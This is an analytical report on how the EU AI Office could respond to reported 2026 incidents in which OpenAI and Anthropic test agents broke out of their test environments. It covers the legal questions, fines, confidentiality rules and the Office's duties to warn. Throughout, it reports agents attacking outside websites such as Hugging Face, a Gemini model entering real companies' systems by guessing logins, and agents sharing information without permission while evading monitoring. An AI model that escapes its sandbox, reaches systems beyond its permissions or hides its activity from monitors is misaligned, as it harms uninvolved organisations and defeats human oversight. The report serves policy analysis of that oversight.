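According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, which works out to about one per 47,000 runs. A company that had not done a similar review could honestly report no incidents and be wrong. Officials therefore need to know how each company searched as well as what it found.

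The question about effects in the EU also matters to the legal dispute because, under the break-out reading, the Commission can act only if an incident affected the EU market. Punto Informatico reports that the agents attacked European websites, among others, which would help the Commission if the companies' answers confirm it.

The question about monitoring is the most useful for early warning. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering or acting. If newer models reveal less of their reasoning, or if what they write no longer reflects how they make decisions, a developer may miss signs that an agent is about to leave its test environment. The answers could help the Office decide which models to examine first.

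Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October about similar losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test after guessing login details, which it had treated as allowed in the test. No request to Google or Meta about a specific incident is publicly known.

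KultureGeek reports that OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, 18 days after the detailed questions went out. That is fast enough for officials to learn about weaknesses the companies had not yet fixed, but slow compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend.

### The planned proceedings

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

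The table separates what is confirmed from what is reported.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | Both companies have informed the Commission of their incidents | A Commission official |
| August | The Commission sends its first formal requests to more than 30 companies | The Commission |
| October | Separate questions about the incidents go to OpenAI and Anthropic | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
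| 6 November | Detailed questions about the incidents go to both | Virkkunen |
| 24 November | The replies arrive | KultureGeek |
| December, or January 2027 | The Commission opens formal proceedings | A plan reported by Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

No decision to open proceedings was publicly known in early December 2026. Since October, several news outlets had described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but at that stage it was only asking questions. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission considered the suspicion serious enough to pursue formally, not that it had found a breach.

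Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument depends on the life-cycle reading, because the company must already have had a duty to assess the risks before the test went wrong. If the Act becomes applicable only when a model escapes, as the official quoted by Punto Informatico said, the earlier failure would not have been a breach, at least for a model not yet on sale. The Commission would probably have to choose between these positions by the time it issues preliminary findings.

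Neither company had replied to Bloomberg's request for comment before publication. If the Commission adopts a decision, either company could challenge it in the EU courts, which would have to rule on the exclusion for testing.

### What the Commission can ask the companies to do

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures from a provider, where they are necessary and appropriate:

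- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the Union
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union
- restricting the supply of a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

The measures the Commission can request under Article 93 do not include compliance with Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most in this case, on risk assessment, incidents and security. The Commission would normally have to evaluate a systemic-risk model before requesting better safeguards for it, and no such evaluation is publicly known. Opening proceedings would not remove this requirement. If the Commission wants to use Article 93 to change how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models, it has a reason to begin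 evaluations soon.

As worded, Article 93 lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first. The request would have to be proportionate, though, and withdrawal suits this case badly. If the model that did most of the damage was never on the market, there is nothing to withdraw. The Commission could ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would affect all its European customers over a failure in how OpenAI ran a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares' article that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and is using another.

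Pandit suggests that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can require, and that these might include restricting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. This restriction would address the cause of the July incidents more directly than taking a product off sale.

The Commission may be able to get such a safeguard by agreement. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. A company might commit to isolate its hacking tests from the internet, have outsiders check the isolation before each major test, and tell the Office within a day if an agent gets out of the test environment. Once the commitments were binding, the Commission could enforce them without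 settling whether the Act covered the original tests. This would probably be the most valuable outcome for early warning, but the company would have to agree.

In an interview reported by Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The advice is sensible, but it concerns release, and OpenAI had not yet released the model it mainly blamed for the attack on Hugging Face.

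### Fines under Article 101

The 3% limit on fines is based on a provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. If its turnover doubled before the Commission reached a decision, the limit would probably double too.

Some press reports give a maximum fine of 7% of turnover. That figure comes from Article 99, which sets fines of up to 7% or €35 million for using AI in ways the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It does not apply when model providers breach their duties.

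The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, giving bad answers, refusing access, or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

Every fine requires intent or negligence. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic intended the attacks, so the Commission would have to prove negligence. The evidence against OpenAI looks stronger, because the company had already caught its agents sharing information without permission, and its monitoring then missed them when they began again. No comparable warning to Anthropic is publicly known. KultureGeek reports that the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's incidents occurred at Irregular, an outside company that ran tests for it. Anthropic could argue that it reasonably relied on a specialist. The Commission could answer that Article 55 places the duty on the provider, and that Anthropic should have checked whether the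 test environment was cut off from the internet.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and take account of commitments made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. If only the period after 2 August 2026 counts, any breach would be shorter, which would favour the companies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A decision could take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be long out of date. The Commission can order interim measures sooner, but only if it makes a preliminary finding that the company broke the AI Act, which again depends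 on whether the Act covers the tests.

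## Whom the AI Office must tell

A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could take years, but the AI Office might learn that a model is dangerous at any time, from a provider's reply, an incident report or its own tests. Most of the people who can limit the damage work elsewhere, for example in a national cybersecurity agency or at the company whose software the model can break into.

The table lists the main provisions of the AI Act under which the Office, or the Commission as a whole, passes on information about general-purpose models. Most concern the steps the Office takes, not the dangers its testers might find, such as a model already on sale that can take control of a records system used by many hospitals.

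| Provision | What the Office or the Commission does | Duty or choice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | Informs the AI Board before it uses its powers after a qualified alert | Duty | None |
| Article 90 | Informs the Board of measures under Articles 91 to 94 | Duty | None |
| Article 92 | Consults the Board before evaluating a model | Duty | None |
| Article 52(6) | Publishes a list of systemic-risk models | Duty | None |
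| Article 75(3) | Gives a national authority information about a model, if the authority needs it to judge a high-risk product | Duty, on request | 30 days |
| Article 78(5) | Shares confidential information with regulators outside the EU | Choice | None |
| Article 112(5) | Reports to the European Parliament and the Council on whether the Office has sufficient powers | Duty | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 112(3) | Publishes a review of the whole Act | Duty | 2 August 2029, then every four years |

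### What the AI Board hears

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, has the broadest right to information. According to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may use its powers after a qualified alert only "after having informed the Board". The Commission does not need the Board's agreement, and it has to inform the Board only if it decides to act. If the Office closes an alert, it does not have to tell governments. This fits badly with Article 66, which gives the Board the task of receiving member states' opinions on qualified alerts, because governments cannot comment on alerts they have not seen.

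Article 90 also requires the Office to inform the Board of "any measure according to Articles 91 to 94". Those articles cover evaluations, corrective measures and requests for information, so on a broad reading the Office must tell governments about every formal request, including the letters of August 2026. But the sentence appears in the paragraph on alerts, and a company or a reluctant official could read it as covering only measures that follow an alert. No alert is publicly known, so on that reading the duty may never have applied. The broad reading is more natural because the sentence refers to "any" measure, but the ambiguity matters to governments that want to know what the Office is asking.

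In the hospital example, the Office would consult the Board before testing the model and inform the Board again if it asked the provider for better safeguards. It would not have to report the test result in between. Officials could hardly explain that request without describing the danger, so governments would probably learn of it, but only after the Office had decided what to ask for.

The Board's members would then have to pass the warning on within their own countries. They are their countries' contact points for the AI Act and are supposed to help coordinate the national authorities that apply it. Those authorities may not include a health ministry or a cybersecurity agency, and the Act does not require a member to alert either of them.

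### What national authorities and the public hear

Only one duty in the table has a deadline measured in days. Under Article 75(3), a national authority investigating a high-risk product can ask the Office for information about the underlying model that it cannot get itself. The authority must already suspect a problem. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. Most of the rules for high-risk products do not apply until December 2027, so authorities will have little reason to use this right before then.

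The AI Act, as quoted by act legal, requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities only "as appropriate". If a provider reports an incident only to the AI Office, the Act does not require the Office to forward the report.

The rules are stricter for the AI products that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company that developed its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 amendment that added most of these stricter rules.

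| Situation | AI products that the Office supervises | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| A provider reports a serious incident | The Office must promptly forward the relevant information to a national authority, if the product is high-risk | No duty to forward it |
| A national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach | The Office must reply within four months, giving reasons if it does not act | The Act does not require the Office to reply or give reasons |
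| The Office plans to restrict or withdraw something | It must notify the authority in each market concerned beforehand | It must inform the Board, with no fixed time |
| The Commission takes a final decision | The Office must publish the company's name, the main content and any penalty | The Act has no matching rule |

The AI Office must forward incident reports to the authority in the country where the provider or its EU representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. If an American company has its representative in Dublin and its product injures patients in Poland, the Office must tell the Irish authority. The Office may also inform the Polish authority, but this rule does not require it to.

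The amendment also applies Article 17 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to the Office's supervision of these products. That article requires authorities to make public any information they consider relevant to protecting end users, which is the closest the Office's rules come to a duty to warn the public. The amendment also gives the Office the corrective powers in Article 16 of the same regulation, so it can require a product's maker to alert users to a risk.

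Many models reach the public through their developer's own chatbot, so these rules could cover many dangers. But they protect end users, the people and businesses that use the product. If a criminal used the chatbot to attack the records of a hospital that had never used it, the hospital would not be an end user. The rules also do not cover products that unrelated companies build on the model, except those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

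For information about the models themselves, the public would have to rely on the list of systemic-risk models, which still does not appear to exist. Even a complete list would give only names, so a hospital could learn that a model was in the category but not that it could break into the hospital's records system. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to one model provider takes effect when the Commission notifies that provider, even if the Commission does not publish it. The Commission usually announces large fines anyway, but a fine comes long after the danger arises.

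### What Article 78 stops the Office from saying

Article 78 requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to maintain confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page lists intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, among the things they must protect. The article also protects investigations, legal proceedings and national security. The EU treaties also bind Commission officials to professional secrecy about companies, even after the officials leave the Commission.

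The Office can still make general statements under these rules. It could announce that the best models can now break into a type of hospital software, and urge hospitals to install an update, without disclosing anything a company had told it in confidence. It could probably also name a model already on sale, because anyone with access could repeat the test. It could not normally publish the provider's internal test report, the weakness in its safeguards or the release date of its next model. Even without Article 78, the Office would have reason to withhold a detailed description of the attack, because it would help criminals.

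Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This exception would help justify disclosure if a provider had hidden a break-in. It would help less if a model was dangerous even though its provider had followed every rule. But the directive also covers disclosures that protect a legitimate interest recognised in law, which might include hospital safety.

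The confidentiality rules leave some room for warnings. Under paragraph 4, as reproduced in *Article 78 confidentiality*, they do not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and national authorities on exchanging information and "the dissemination of warnings". The paragraph does not define a warning. An official who wanted to call the maker of the hospital software could rely on paragraph 4, but a cautious lawyer would answer that it only preserves rights and duties that exist elsewhere, and ask which one the official was using.

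The Office may also want to tell people outside the EU, since the same records system may run in British or American hospitals. Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if it has an arrangement with them that keeps the information secret. Britain's AI Security Institute enforces no laws, so it is unclear whether it counts as one. That is awkward because the institute tested Mythos months before any EU body did and would probably understand the Office's findings better than most regulators.

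Article 78 also makes it harder to track dangers over time, because authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. If the Office collected test results to check one company's compliance, it might have to delete them when the check ended. Analysts would then be unable to compare them with a later model's results to see whether hacking ability had risen. The Office could reduce the problem by stating a broader purpose in its requests, if Article 91 allows that purpose.

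### No general duty to warn

No provision in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, or in the section on their supervision, requires the Office to warn the public or the member states of a danger it has identified. The Commission has wide discretion over whom to tell and when. If the Office found the hospital flaw and told nobody outside the Commission until it had finished negotiating with the provider, it would be hard to identify a rule it had broken.

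The Commission's decision of January 2024, which created the AI Office, lists monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks from general-purpose models among the Office's tasks, including by responding to alerts from the scientific panel. But the decision does not specify when the Office must report what it finds.

The Act is clearer about what others must tell the Commission than about whom the AI Office must tell. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident involving a high-risk product, whether or not they have acted on it. When the Commission requests information for its reviews, Article 112 requires the Board and the member states to provide it "without undue delay".

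### The reviews under Article 112

The periodic reviews are the only occasions on which the Act requires the Commission to report on the regime as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out several, with different subjects and readers:

- Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council.
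- By 2 August 2028, it must report to them on whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and whether to upgrade the Office and increase its resources.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must publish a review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
- By 2 August 2031, it must report on how enforcement has worked in the first years.

None of these is a warning about a particular model. The most frequent, the annual assessment, is about what people use AI for, so it would cover a danger in a model only if that danger suggested a new practice to ban or a new high-risk use. The Office must also develop a method for judging levels of risk to guide the reviews, but that too concerns AI products rather than models.

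The reviews could still change the Office's duties. If the Office kept quiet about a danger in 2026, the August 2028 report would be the natural place to consider whether the Office should have been required to disclose it. That report would come about 20 months after the events, and Article 112 requires the Commission to send it to the Parliament and the Council but does not require publication.

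### The briefings of November 2026

The Office already tells governments and outside experts more than the law requires. On 16 November 2026 it met the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, civil society groups and others that advises the Commission and the Board. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, officials described the Office's enforcement work and its plans for cybersecurity. The Forum also discussed a "stocktaking" of AI developments covering capabilities, incidents, industrial use and the automation of AI research and development.

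Two days later the AI Board discussed a stocktaking on the same four subjects. The matching lists suggest that both bodies heard much the same briefing. These subjects are useful for early warning, because a rise in capabilities or in the automation of research can show up before anyone is harmed.

It is much harder to judge what the audiences learned. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) covers the stocktaking in one sentence, which lists its subjects but no findings. The agenda also included industrial policy, help for small companies and tests of self-driving vehicles. The published account of the Forum's meeting mentions enforcement, but the account of the Board's does not, although it is the Board that has a legal right to hear about it. The Commission may have just left enforcement out of a short news item.

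Companies sit on the Advisory Forum, so the Office could not have shown the Forum a competitor's test results. The Board is better suited to receive confidential evidence, because its members are officials bound by the confidentiality rules in Article 78. An outline of general trends would suit both, which may be why the subjects were identical.

The Board's regular meetings are also too far apart for urgent warnings. The Board held its third meeting on 24 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), and its tenth on 18 November 2026, an average of about one every 12 weeks. If the Office found the hospital flaw on 19 November and waited for the next meeting, due in early March, governments would hear of it about 15 weeks later. The Office could write to the members sooner, but no rule sets a deadline for doing so. The minutes of the March 2025 meeting are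 dated 30 days after it, so the public is likely to learn any further details late as well.

Until now, the country holding the rotating presidency of the Council has chaired the Board, but under rules that members endorsed in November, they will elect a chair for two years. This will give the Office a steadier contact among the national governments, which may help if it needs to reach all of them quickly.

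The Office is not known to publish regular reports on dangerous trends. The Commission says the job of its new European AI Observatory is to "monitor and boost the uptake of AI in key sectors". The Observatory will count how many businesses use AI, and it would be an odd source of warnings because it has an interest in promoting adoption. Outsiders who want to follow incidents or the growth of training runs rely on bodies such as the OECD and Epoch AI.

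### A regulator or a warning service?

The Commission holds that the AI Act already equips Europe for these risks. Verdict reported that when enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" and described the Act as a durable framework for dealing with them. On this view, companies must look for dangers, the Office checks that they have looked properly, and the scientific panel raises the alarm if both miss something. One advantage is that developers know their models best, and a regulator that can fine them will get answers that an observer would not. But the arrangement includes no step at which the Office informs the people whom a model could harm.

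Virkkunen also warned in November that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. She said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Her warning prepares politicians for more incidents, but it is too general for a hospital or a software company to act on.

In May 2026, before the Office had its enforcement powers, Christoph proposed judging what kind of regulator it would become by when it sent information requests. Sending them early to all the Code's signatories would establish routine supervision and find gaps before they became accepted practice, while waiting for a specific failure would show that the Office meant to react. The record is mixed. The Office wrote to more than 30 companies within weeks of getting its powers, but it asked OpenAI and Anthropic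 about loss of control only after their models had attacked other organisations.

Christoph worried more that the regime might produce "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information". He wanted the Office to produce information that other countries' regulators could use, and mentioned an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The Office could share confidential findings through that network only under the secrecy arrangements that Article 78 requires, so anything it wants to share quickly would have to leave out companies' secrets.

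Some governments want more than the Act provides. EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, and Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report, describes a call by Estonia and Finland, which also stressed the technology's benefits, for a common EU mechanism to respond to serious AI incidents. Unlike a warning unit, this mechanism would act after the harm, but it would need a quick way for the Office and 27 governments to reach one another, and warnings could use the same route. The summit made no major decisions, and none were expected.

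The summit also showed how much help leaders need with this subject. An outside scientist, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, warned them that AI could outgrow people's ability to control it. Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian account of a Politico article, quotes a senior European official as admitting that leaders would not pretend to be experts in AI. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were much more important things, and the talks soon turned to Ukraine. A briefing on model capabilities would also have to compete with other subjects for attention, and somebody would have to explain what it meant for hospitals or power stations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, about a month before the Board next meets.

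The policy organisations that wrote the open letter of November want the Office to be a tougher regulator, but for monitoring they ask the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for weaknesses and advises governments on them.

The EU has a closer precedent of its own in the European Systemic Risk Board, which it created in 2010 after the financial crisis. The board's tasks by law include issuing warnings when it considers a risk to the financial system significant, and publishing them where appropriate. In September 2022, it warned of severe risks to financial stability in the EU. It does not supervise or fine banks, and it can issue a warning even if nobody has broken a rule.

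A separate body of this kind for AI could warn about a model even if its provider had done nothing wrong, and companies might talk more freely to officials who could not fine them. But it would depend on the AI Office for evidence, because only the Office can demand a provider's documents or access to its models. A warning unit inside the Office would have access to that evidence, but it would compete with the rest of the Office for the same few specialists, and a provider's lawyers might treat each of its questions as the start of a case.
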